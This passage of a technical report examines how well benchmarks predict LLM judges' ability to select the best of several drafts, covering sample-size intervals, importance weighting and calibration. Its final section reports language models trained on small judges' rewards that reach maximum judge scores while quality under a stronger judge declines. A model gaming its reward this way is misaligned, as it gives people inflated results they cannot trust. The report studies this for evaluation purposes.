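Selection works better on the slice, even though the global correlation is lower there. Less of the slice's label variance lies between prompts, so its global correlation is closer to its within-prompt correlation. The higher recovery may not result from taking candidates from one model, since the subject and the type of label also differ.

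In another test, Landesberg used four candidates per prompt and compared the slice with 300 prompts from RewardBench 2. Recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2 and 31.8% on the slice. If exactly one of the four responses on RewardBench 2 is right, a recovery of 86.7% means finding it about 90% of the time. A team that had seen only this result would greatly overestimate how well the judge chooses on the slice. Here too the task changed along with the source of the candidates, so the 55-point gap shows how unreliable a forecast can be, but not how much of the error comes from mixing models.

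Malik and colleagues came closest to isolating that effect. While developing the factuality part of RewardBench 2, they compared taking all four responses to a question from one model with drawing them at random from the whole pool. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. It seems a carefully built mixed benchmark need not mislead. Many models contributed both accurate and inaccurate responses, so recognizing which model wrote a response may not have helped much. The team also discarded the roughly 30% of cases where GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on which response was accurate. That may have removed the subtlest mistakes, on which the two versions could have differed more.

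For the part on precise instructions, the same team did require all the answers to a prompt to come from a single source. Otherwise a reward model might have had to choose between an excellent answer that broke the instruction and a poor answer that followed it, and it isn't obvious which is better.

### When the outcome is a trained model

Some studies also train a model on the judge's choices, which can give different results from selection alone. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of the model on each set of choices, then collected 12,190 blind votes from users. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's human votes, which compare different models, was a better predictor of the trained copy's results than its accuracy on the single-model sets with checkable answers. Users were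 voting on what they liked, so the type of label apparently mattered more than the source of the candidates.

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, a conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measure and subject, and the highest of many estimated correlations tends to be an overestimate.

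A benchmark can predict how well a reward model selects responses but still be a poor guide to how well it works in training. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and made the best selections. But when they used it to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu's average score rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. Reward models built on Tulu itself often raised that score to about 60, despite their lower benchmark scores.

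The four main comparisons used different generators and labels, so the last column of this table isn't a ranking:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the candidates, and how many per prompt | Reference label | Link between benchmark and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, 16 | mostly correctness checks | correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models |
| *RM-Bench* | Tulu 2 13B, several | correctness in code and mathematics | higher scores go with larger gains |
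| RewardBench, compared with JETTS | eight generators, 10 | mostly correctness checks | positive, but small judges look too good |
| PPE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16 | human votes after training | correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models |

### The case for cross-policy benchmarks

If the shop wants to know which vendor's model is best on average, a cross-policy benchmark is the right design, and the evidence for it is strong. In PPE, GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7% of the human votes on single pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.97, though eight other judges and reward models agreed with more of the individual votes. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between agreement on single pairs and agreement on rankings. Landesberg also accepts global measures for this purpose, provided someone checks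 the judge for bias. A cross-policy benchmark is also right for routing, where software sends each question to one of several models, and for choosing among replies from several models.

Mixed benchmarks also include a far wider range of people and prompts than a shop could gather on its own. PPE's votes come from 6,120 people and cover prompts in over 121 languages. A judge that handles mistakes from 20 models well is less likely to fail when the shop replaces its assistant next year, and a test on this year's drafts reveals little about that risk. Using responses from several models also protects against bias. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model they were built on, so a benchmark with responses from only one model could favor judges built on that model.

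Benchmarks also save money, because labels paid for once can be used to test any number of judges. The results can all be compared. Malik and colleagues needed only about 30 hours of GPU time to run RewardBench 2 on some 160 models. However, this advantage comes from storing labeled responses, whether they come from one model or several. PPE and JETTS offer stored responses from single generators, which a team can reuse just as cheaply.

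Cross-policy results can even identify the judges that select best. Landesberg ran five judges on the same 500 prompts from his main benchmark:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

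The global correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, so a team that chose its judge by global correlation would have picked the right one, at least on this benchmark. The within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were close anyway. But all three columns describe the same responses, so the table can't show whether the order would be the same on one assistant's drafts.

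### Features that go with better prediction

A benchmark seems to predict selection better when its subject and labels match the intended use. The mathematics results in RewardBench 2 and the human votes in PPE both support this. Matching the difficulty of the candidates probably helps too. JETTS and the mathematics slice both suggest that a judge's score on easy or mixed sets does little to predict how it will handle one model's hard cases.

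The form of the choice may also matter. Landesberg cites *IF-RewardBench* (2026), by Wen, Niu and colleagues, for the argument that judging whole lists of responses is closer to practical use than judging isolated pairs. In his own experiments with GPT-5 as the judge, the better method changed with the number of responses. With two responses, comparing them directly gave a recovery of 61.2%, against 21.1% for scoring each separately. With four, comparing all six pairs gave 68.6%, against 79.8% for separate scores. The second experiment had only 40 prompts, and its recovery for separate scores is far above the 21% in the main benchmark, so the levels aren't comparable. In JETTS, by contrast, pairwise comparison usually beat separate ratings with ten candidates. Neither method is always better, so a team that plans to score four drafts separately should look for results on that exact procedure.

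Even the judge's instructions can change the picture. Frick and colleagues tested several judges with two different prompts, one from the Arena-Hard benchmark and one from AlpacaEval:

| Judge and prompt | Agreement with human votes, different models | Accuracy on right–wrong pairs, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 63% |
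| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |

Changing the prompt shifted Claude 3.5's score by two points on the mixed pairs and nine on the single-model pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt that did slightly better on the mixed pairs did worse on the single-model pairs. A team that had tuned its prompt on human votes could therefore have chosen the wrong one for checking its own model's answers. However, the two sets of pairs were also labeled differently, so the source of the candidates may not explain these results.

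Almost all of this evidence is correlational. None of these studies changed one feature of a benchmark and then measured whether the benchmark predicted selection better. Malik and colleagues varied the source of the responses in their factuality experiment, but they compared two versions of a benchmark with each other, not with actual selection.

The large correlations come from many judges choosing among the same generator's responses, so they show only that judges with higher benchmark scores tend to be better selectors. To forecast the gain from one particular judge, you would need to test that judge with many generators. JETTS comes nearest, with eight generators, and it found that the same judge could help a small model and harm a large one. The shop can therefore reasonably use RewardBench 2 scores to cut a list of ten judges to two or three, but not to estimate how many more customers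 will get the right refund.

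## What a 24-prompt pilot can and cannot show

To estimate how much a judge would improve its assistant's replies, the shop has to test the shortlisted judges on that assistant's own drafts. Landesberg's 24-prompt pilot was a test of this kind. He took the prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with anonymous models, and had Llama 3.3 70B write four fresh responses to each. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference labels. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, so the pilot is more useful as an example of how to design such a test than as a measure of current judges.

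The judge's scores had a global correlation of 0.70 with the labels but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.29. The judge gave both drafts the same score in 69.4% of pairs. Its top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its recovery was 2.2%. If these numbers are right, a shop using this judge would pay for three extra drafts and four judge calls per customer with almost no benefit.

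The 24 prompts give 144 pairs, of which 100 tied. Guessing would find the best draft on six of the 24 prompts on average, and the judge's top-1 accuracy corresponds to about 6.6. The count can be fractional because a judge that ties the best draft with one other has an even chance of picking it. One more correct choice would have raised it to 31.6%, about the level in the main benchmark.

### What differs from the main benchmark

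It is tempting to set the pilot's 2.2% beside the benchmark's 21.0% and conclude that judges do much worse when all candidates come from one policy. Landesberg's conclusion cites the two figures one after the other. But almost everything else changed as well:

| | Main benchmark | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 24 |
| Candidates | four stored responses from three policies | four fresh draws from one policy |
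| Judge | GPT-5, according to Landesberg | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Reference labels | scores that came with the dataset | GPT-5.2 |
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Top-1 accuracy | about 32% | 27.4% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 2.2% |

Any of these changes could have affected recovery. The candidate sets also differ less than they appear to, because the benchmark's sets already include two samples from one policy.

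Comparing GPT-4.1-mini only with itself removes one of the differences. On 500 prompts from the main benchmark, this judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.47 and recovered 43.6%. In a separate audit of 100 prompts, it recovered 26.2%. Its three recovery figures range from 2.2% to 43.6%, and even the two from larger samples differ by 17 points.

It is even somewhat uncertain which model was the benchmark's judge. The responses appear to be the ones Landesberg and Narayan collected for their earlier paper, in which GPT-5 provided the labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. Landesberg now names GPT-5 as the judge, but some of his other results would fit the earlier description better. GPT-5.2's scores have a global correlation of 0.87 with the labels, while the scores attributed to GPT-5 reach only 0.47. That is close to the 0.49 that GPT-4.1-nano reached in another test,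 with GPT-5.2 as the reference. Landesberg may have scored the responses again with GPT-5 and a different prompt, so this doesn't prove a mix-up. But it leaves some doubt about how strong the benchmark's judge was, and therefore about what the pilot's judge is being compared with.

Noise in the labels may also have made measured recovery too low. Landesberg and Narayan could run GPT-5 only at a temperature of 1, so its labels were partly random, and they did not score any response twice. If GPT-5.2's labels in the pilot were noisy in the same way, some of the apparent differences between drafts were noise. The perfect selector used to define recovery would benefit from that noise, but no judge can predict it. The underestimate would be largest where the drafts are most alike.

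### How precise the pilot is

Landesberg gives the pilot's results without intervals, but his main benchmark allows a rough calculation. Recovery there was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.8% to 23.2%, or about ±2.2 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so an interval based on 24 prompts should be wider by a factor of about 14.4:

$$2.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{5000}{24}} \approx 2.2 \times 14.4 \approx 32$$

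The same scaling gives about ±10 points for top-1 accuracy and ±0.45 for the within-prompt correlation:

| Measure | Pilot result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.29 | −0.16 to 0.74 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 27.4% | 17% to 37% |
| Recovery | 2.2% | −30% to 34% |

These intervals are approximate because they assume that results vary from prompt to prompt about as much in the pilot as in the benchmark, even though the judge, candidates and labels differ. The interval for top-1 accuracy is also based on scores that give partial credit for ties. If the software instead picked one of the tied drafts, and each pick counted as right or wrong, the interval would be about ±18 points.

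The intervals are still too wide to settle the main question. The range for recovery includes the benchmark's 21%, zero, and values at which the judge would do harm. The range for the within-prompt correlation includes values that would make the judge useless and values that would make it very good. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4, and a test with 24 prompts usually can't show whether a judge is above or below that level.

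The calculation counts prompts, not responses, because each prompt produces only one choice. The four drafts for a prompt also answer the same question, so an unusual question affects all of them. If Llama had written 40 drafts per prompt, the pilot would have had 960 responses but still only 24 choices. Landesberg follows the same logic in his main benchmark, calculating intervals by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random from the data. Landesberg and Narayan do the same.

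Treating the 96 responses as independent would make the pilot seem much more precise than it is. A textbook formula that does this, adjusting only for the 24 averages that were subtracted, gives about ±0.21 for the within-prompt correlation, and the scaled interval is twice as wide. This is probably because prompts contribute very unequally. If one of a prompt's four drafts is much worse than the others, that prompt affects the correlation more than several prompts with four similar drafts. Likewise, if three of the 24 prompts account for most of the difference between a perfect choice and a random one, the pilot's recovery depends mainly on the choices made for those three.

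### Small samples and standard intervals

Scaling an interval by a square root relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor with few observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the theorem are suitable for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow for small ones. They recommend other frequentist or Bayesian methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples.

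If a judge found the best draft on all 24 prompts, the usual formula for a proportion's confidence interval would give 100% ± 0, as if further testing could never turn up a mistake. An exact binomial interval would run from about 86% to 100%.

The pilot's top-1 accuracy is far from 100%, but recovery is hard to estimate for a different reason. It is the gain divided by the maximum gain, and both have to be estimated from the same 24 prompts. Resampling the prompts doesn't fully solve this, because it can't add kinds of prompt that the sample missed. The margin of ±32 points is therefore more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

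The scaling seems to work reasonably well for a few hundred prompts or more. When Landesberg re-estimated the benchmark's recovery using labels for only about 490 of the prompts, his interval ran from 17.3% to 29.1%, or ±5.9 points, compared with the ±7.0 that the scaling predicts. His estimator also uses the judge's scores on the unlabeled prompts, which may explain why the interval is a little narrower.

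On this basis, a test with four drafts per prompt would need roughly the following numbers:

| Prompts | Labels | Approximate interval for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 96 | ±32 points |
| 50 | 200 | ±22 points |
| 100 | 400 | ±16 points |
| 240 | 960 | ±10 points |
| 500 | 2,000 | ±7 points |
| 970 | 3,880 | ±5 points |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | ±2.2 points |

With 240 prompts, the shop could tell a recovery of 21% from zero, but it would need about 700 to tell it from 15%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts, so before adding more, the shop should ask whether the extra precision would change its decision.

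The pilot's 2.2% is a poor basis for planning the next test. The pilot is compatible with a true recovery of either 2.2% or 21%, but the shop would need about 5,000 prompts for the interval to exclude zero in the first case and about 55 in the second. The usual advice in clinical trials is not to take a treatment's expected effect from a small pilot, but to use the pilot to find practical faults and get a rough idea of how much results vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which deals with planning the precision of model evaluations from earlier results, cites work on how large a pilot should be for a cluster-randomized trial. Such a trial assigns whole groups, e.g. all the patients of one clinic, to the same treatment. It resembles a test of best-of-n selection in that the number of groups limits its precision, however many individuals each group contains.

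### Could the 2.2% be chance?

Judges with a similar within-prompt correlation recovered much more in the larger samples. With a correlation of 0.27, the benchmark's judge recovered 21.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8%. Assuming normal distributions and no ties, the pilot's correlation of 0.29 would imply a recovery of 29%. If the judge's true recovery was 22%, about one in nine pilots of this size would show a recovery of 2.2% or less. A result that low is unusual but not remarkable, and it would happen more often if the interval is too narrow.

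Ties alone probably don't explain the low figure. The pilot's tie rate was only three points higher than the benchmark's, and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 47.7% despite tying 59.7% of pairs. Landesberg simulated coarser scoring scales while keeping the judge's noise constant. Recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 possible scores and 40.8% with five, which is still most of the continuous-score figure.

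It's harder to attribute the whole gap between 2.2% and the same judge's 43.6% to chance. Based on the rough intervals, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The candidates and labels also differed, so there are other possible explanations, and the evidence doesn't favor any one of them. Chance could easily explain the gap between 2.2% and the same judge's 26.2% in the 100-prompt audit.

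When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, the result was similar to the pilot's, with the same within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%. This makes chance a somewhat less convincing explanation for the pilot's result. Perhaps some cheap judges can identify weak responses but not reliably pick out the best ones. The labels can't fully explain the low recovery, because GPT-5-mini recovered 52% in the same comparison, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.54.

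A judge can have a decent within-prompt correlation and still choose badly, because the correlation uses all four drafts while the choice depends only on which draft scores highest. For example, a judge might score the earlier drafts, with labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, at 85, 90, 70 and 70. The correlation for this prompt is 0.46, since the two weakest drafts got the lowest scores, but the judge picks the second draft and recovery is −27%. Such cases should mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts unless the judge has a real weakness in identifying the best draft, but a handful of them can bring recovery down to zero over 24 prompts.

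### What directional evidence means

Landesberg himself calls the pilot "directional evidence" and its magnitudes preliminary. (Elsewhere he uses "directional" in a technical sense, for a judge's ability to order the responses to one prompt.) Directional evidence can support a claim that one quantity is larger than another, or that a problem exists, without showing how large the difference or the problem is. Some of the pilot's results are strong enough to support claims of this kind.

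The pilot is large enough to show that the judge ties often. The 144 pairs are not independent, because a prompt with four similar drafts can produce six ties at once. But even if every prompt had produced either six ties or none, the interval around the tie rate would be only about ±18 points, so this judge probably ties at least half of its pairs on prompts and drafts like these. The pilot doesn't show whether the judge overlooked real differences or had few to find.

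The claim that global agreement exceeds within-prompt agreement is also supported, though mainly by other evidence. The pilot's within-prompt correlation of 0.29 is too imprecise to prove much, but the global figure was also higher in the main benchmark, in the mathematics slice and for all five judges that Landesberg compared. Unsurprisingly, the same pattern appears in the pilot's fresh draws from a single policy.

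The pilot cannot show how much of the possible gain the judge captures. The estimate is 2%, but its range is more than 60 points wide, so it would be wrong to report it as a measurement. It would be just as wrong to say that the judge does no better than chance, since the same data are compatible with the judge capturing 30% of the possible gain.

The pilot also can't show that choosing among drafts from one policy is harder than choosing among drafts from several. That would require a test that keeps the judge, labels and prompts the same and changes only the drafts. The pilot's results were also mixed, with lower recovery than in the benchmark but a slightly higher within-prompt correlation. The good reasons to expect drafts of similar quality to be harder to rank come from theory and other experiments.

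The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin describe two ways a statistically significant result from a small, noisy study can mislead. It can have the wrong sign, or it can exaggerate the size of the effect. We can estimate both errors for a 24-prompt test. Its standard error for recovery is about 16 points, so only results above 32% or below −32% would be significant. If the true recovery is 21%, about a quarter of such tests reach significance, and their results average about 41%, twice the true value. If the true recovery is 5%, only about 6% reach significance. Those results exaggerate the size of the effect nearly eightfold on average, and about one in five has the wrong sign.

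Landesberg's result isn't significant, so neither error applies to it directly. But people apply a similar filter when they decide which results to repeat. If ten teams each ran a 24-prompt pilot, a recovery of 2% or 60% would attract more attention than one of 20%. The shop would apply the same filter if it piloted five judges on 24 prompts each and bought the winner. Part of the winner's score would probably be luck, so the shop should expect it to do worse in use.

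A small test can still detect a very good judge. If GPT-4.1-mini had recovered 80% in the pilot, the same rough interval would have excluded both zero and 40%. Reading the 96 drafts and their scores can also reveal faults worth fixing before the shop pays for 960 labels. For example, three of the four drafts for a prompt might usually be identical, the judge might give 85 to every polite draft, or replies the shop would never send might have high labels.

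### A larger test in the existing data

Researchers can study selection within one policy without generating or labeling anything new. For each prompt, the benchmark includes two responses from the same policy, which Landesberg and Narayan call "base" and "clone". After they removed some prompts for technical reasons, 4,961 remained with complete data, including judge scores and labels for both responses.

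With two candidates, recovery has a simple form. Let d be the difference between the two labels for prompt x, and let s be 1 if the judge prefers the better response, −1 if it prefers the worse one and 0 if it ties them. Then:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,|d_x|}{\sum_x |d_x|}$$

Suppose the labels differ by 10 points on one prompt and by 5 on each of two others. If the judge is right on the first, wrong on the second and calls the third a tie, recovery is (10 − 5) / 20, or 25%. With nearly 5,000 prompts and a tie rate like the benchmark's, the result would probably be accurate to within about three percentage points.

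Comparing recovery across pairs would be even more useful. The benchmark's four ordinary responses form six pairs per prompt, and only the pair of base and clone is within-policy. Someone could calculate recovery for that pair, for base and the larger model, and for base and the version with the modified system prompt. The prompts, judge and labels would be the same, so this would come much closer than the pilot to showing whether choosing within one policy is harder.

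Nobody seems to have published this test. Landesberg and Narayan used the clone to check whether the judge's calibrated scores were right on average for each policy, and the clone passed. That doesn't show whether the judge can tell a good base response from a worse clone response to the same question.

The test would use pairs of stored responses rather than sets of four fresh ones, and its result would apply only to one judge and an old Llama model. Label noise would also matter more than in the cross-policy pairs, because two responses from one policy may differ so little that GPT-5's randomness decides which gets the higher label. Scoring a few hundred of the pairs again would show how often there is a change in which response scores higher.

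## Why stored responses cannot simply replace fresh draws

A larger test needs hundreds of new labels, which take weeks to collect. Suppose the shop already has labels for drafts it saved in March, four for each of 500 questions, but rewrote the assistant's instructions in June. It might keep the March labels and try to correct for the change by giving more weight to the drafts that today's assistant would be likely to write.

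### Reweighting old responses

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Each stored response gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$W = \frac{\pi'(A \mid X)}{\pi_0(A \mid X)}$$

Here X is the prompt, A is the stored response, π₀ is the old policy that generated it, and π′ is the new policy. A response that the new policy is twice as likely to generate as the old one counts double. The weighted average of the labels then estimates the new policy's average label, as long as the old policy could have generated any response that the new one might.

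Suppose the assistant answers a complaint about a broken parcel either by asking for a photo or by granting the refund at once. It asked for a photo 80% of the time in March but does so only 20% of the time today. The March photo requests therefore get a weight of 0.25 (20/80), and the immediate refunds get a weight of 4 (80/20). If photo requests have an average label of 0.60 and immediate refunds 0.90, the unweighted March average is 0.66. The weighted average is 0.84, the same as fresh draws would give.

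The correction makes the estimate less precise. In 100 March replies, the 20 immediate refunds carry 80% of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on those 20 labels. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

In the example it is 100² / 325, or about 31. The 100 old replies are worth roughly 31 fresh ones.

This example has only two possible replies, whereas a language model writes each reply as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is also a product. A 200-token reply has a weight of about 370 (1.03²⁰⁰) if the new policy makes every token 3% more likely, and about 0.002 (0.97²⁰⁰) if it makes every token 3% less likely.

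If the log ratios of the tokens vary independently with variance v, the log ratio of a response with L tokens is roughly normal with variance Lv, and the effective sample size is the actual sample size times e^(−Lv). Suppose the new instructions typically change a token's probability by about 10%, so that v is 0.01. The effective sample size is then 37% of the actual one for responses of 100 tokens, 14% for 200 tokens and 0.7% for 500 tokens.

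### A test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on their benchmark, and it didn't work even after they smoothed out the extreme weights, which they had expected to be enough. They used the stored responses of the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with its standard system prompt, to estimate the average labels of the other four policies. To get the weights, they fed each stored response to the other policy and recorded the probability it gave to each token. They ran each method 1,250 times with different numbers of prompts and labels, and counted how often it put a pair of policies in the right order.

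| Method | Policy pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Stored responses, raw weights | 38.3% |
| Stored responses, stabilized weights | 47.1% |
| Fresh draws, raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| Fresh draws, scores calibrated against labels | 91.8% |
| Fresh draws, calibration that also uses response length | 94.4% |
| Stored and fresh responses combined, same calibration | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the fresh draws, since even raw judge scores on fresh responses were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Adding the stored responses to the fresh ones didn't help.

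The effective sample sizes explain part of the failure:

| Policy to estimate | Effective share, raw weights | Effective share, stabilized weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger Llama model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

For the modified system prompt, which is the same kind of change as the shop's new instructions, 4,961 stored responses were worth about 30. The clone is the same policy that wrote the responses, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective share 100%. The share was only 26%, so the measured probabilities contained large errors. Landesberg and Narayan suspect differences in how the software split text into tokens and small variations in the provider's calculations. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't let customers measure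 the probability of a given response from their chat models. A shop that rents such a model couldn't calculate the weights at all.

Stabilizing replaces each weight with a smoother one that depends only on the judge's score. This removed the extreme weights and raised the effective share above 80%, but the ordering of the policies stayed close to chance. For the three ordinary policies, the stabilized estimates had a typical error of about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, much the same as with calibrated scores on fresh draws. The error was probably this small because the nearly equal weights returned something close to the old policy's own average, and the three policies happened to be of similar quality. Estimates like these can be close to the true value for every policy without showing which policy is better.

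### Responses the old policy rarely wrote

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the stored responses, so it can't be used to check whether they include the kind of response that matters. If today's assistant offers store credit and the March assistant never did, reweighting the March labels can't show how good those offers are.

Landesberg and Narayan measure this with coverage. They define a region of responses that are typical of the new policy, chosen so that 90% of its responses fall inside, and count how many stored responses fall there too. They then derive a lower limit on the standard error of a reweighted average:

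$$\text{SE} \geq \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta\,n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here α is the new policy's share of responses in the region (0.9), β is the old policy's share (the coverage), n is the number of stored responses, and σ is the smallest amount of noise in the labels in the region. The last factor grows as the two policies differ more inside the region. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reweighting when coverage is below 70%, and only the clone passed that threshold.

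Low coverage explains less of the failure than this threshold suggests. At 19% coverage, α/√β is about 2.1, so poor coverage alone roughly doubles the error. Landesberg and Narayan report that the limit is 24 to 61 times higher for the three policies that differ from the old one, so most of the increase must come from the last factor. That factor is hard to estimate when the measured probabilities are wrong, and Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of poor coverage and measurement error.

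They also ran a simulation with exact probabilities. With medium and large changes of policy, coverage fell from over 80% for sequences of 25 tokens to under 1% for 400 tokens. The error of the reweighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold, while that of fresh draws stayed at about 0.01. The simulated tokens were independent of each other, unlike words in a real reply, so these numbers don't apply directly in practice. But they suggest that more accurate probabilities alone wouldn't make reweighting work for long responses. It can still work for short outputs, such as when the assistant only assigns each complaint to one of five categories.

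All these results concern a policy's average quality. Reweighting should do even worse for best-of-n selection, which chooses among several drafts, because the shop would have to reweight whole sets of drafts. The weight of a set of four independent drafts is the product of their four weights, so the effective share of sets is at most about the fourth power of the share for single drafts. Even the clone's 26% would shrink to about 0.5%, equivalent to two or three of the shop's 500 sets.

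### Checking the average on new responses

A more promising approach is to use the March labels only to calibrate the judge, which means learning what label usually goes with each judge score. If March drafts with a score of 80 had an average label of 0.70, the calibrated score for 80 is 0.70. The shop then generates fresh drafts, has the judge score them and averages the calibrated scores. This method ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

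It works only if the relation between scores and labels still holds on average for the new policy. If the June instructions made the replies longer and the judge likes long replies, a score of 80 might now go with a label of 0.60. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labeling 50 to 200 fresh responses from each new policy and testing whether the average gap is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[Y - f(S, X)\right] = 0$$

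Here Y is the label and f(S, X) is the calibrated score, which can also use other information, such as the length of the response. They call this a test of transport, meaning a test of whether the calibration carries over to another policy. The average gap equals the error in the estimated policy average.

The clone, the larger model and the modified system prompt all passed, but the unhelpful policy failed, with calibrated scores that were 0.31 too high. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini failed when it judged its own code, with calibrated scores that were 0.065 too high. When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend either collecting labels from it to recalibrate or not reporting an absolute value for it.

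The number of labels limits how informative a pass is. If labels typically differ from calibrated scores by 0.2, the margin of error for the average gap is about ±0.055 with 50 labels and ±0.028 with 200. A gap of 0.31 would be obvious, but a gap of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed and is enough to reverse the order of two similar assistants. Errors can also cancel out across topics, for example if the judge overrates answers about refunds and underrates answers about delivery times by the same amount.

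Errors can cancel out within a single prompt, which is the more serious problem when choosing among drafts. If the four drafts with labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 have calibrated scores of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.90, in that order, the average gap is zero, so the judge passes, but the shop sends the worst draft.

Calibration can't repair this either. If it only maps higher scores to higher expected labels, the drafts stay in the same order, apart from some new ties. Landesberg calibrated five judges' scores this way. Their global correlations rose by about 23% on average, while recovery changed by −0.3 percentage points. When he also used response length, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges ordered fewer of the untied pairs correctly. He attributes the higher recovery to length breaking ties, which doesn't mean the longer or shorter draft was better.

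### Selection changes what customers receive

The transport test uses ordinary draws from the policy, but customers receive the drafts that the judge picks. A draft can win because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so the winners' scores are too high on average. This is known as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

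With normally distributed scores, the winner of four drafts scores 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its expected quality is that figure times the within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's main benchmark the correlation was 0.27 (whichever model the judge really was), so the winner's quality is only 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. The other 0.75 is the judge's error. The gap widens with the number of drafts:

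| Drafts per prompt | Winner's judge score, in standard deviations above the mean | Winner's quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.56 |

Suppose judge scores and labels both have a standard deviation of 10 points among drafts for the same question. After the shop introduces best-of-four selection, the average judge score of the replies it sends rises by about 10 points, but the real improvement is just under 3 points. A manager who looks only at the average judge score would mistake the 10-point rise for the real improvement.

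Calibrated scores would probably also overstate the gain from selection. Landesberg's published figures imply that a judge score 10 points higher goes with a label about 8 points higher across all prompts, but only about 4 points higher among responses to the same prompt. The usual calibration, fitted to pooled data, would therefore predict about twice the actual gain. Even if it is accurate on average for ordinary drafts, it can be wrong for selected ones.

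Selection also affects which responses the shop has stored. Most companies log only the reply the customer received. Such a log contains one draft per question, already selected by the judge, so it gives the judge no alternatives to choose between. To test selection, the shop also needs the three drafts it didn't send.

### Training and updates change the policy

When the judge only picks among drafts, the assistant keeps writing the same kinds of drafts. But if the shop trains the assistant on the judge's scores, the drafts shift toward whatever the judge rewards.

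In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a relatively strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge to score stored responses from a pool of other models from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three small language models for up to 1,200 steps. On 1,000 new prompts, Liu and colleagues compared the training judge's scores with the gold-standard judge's.

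With judges that scored immediately, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

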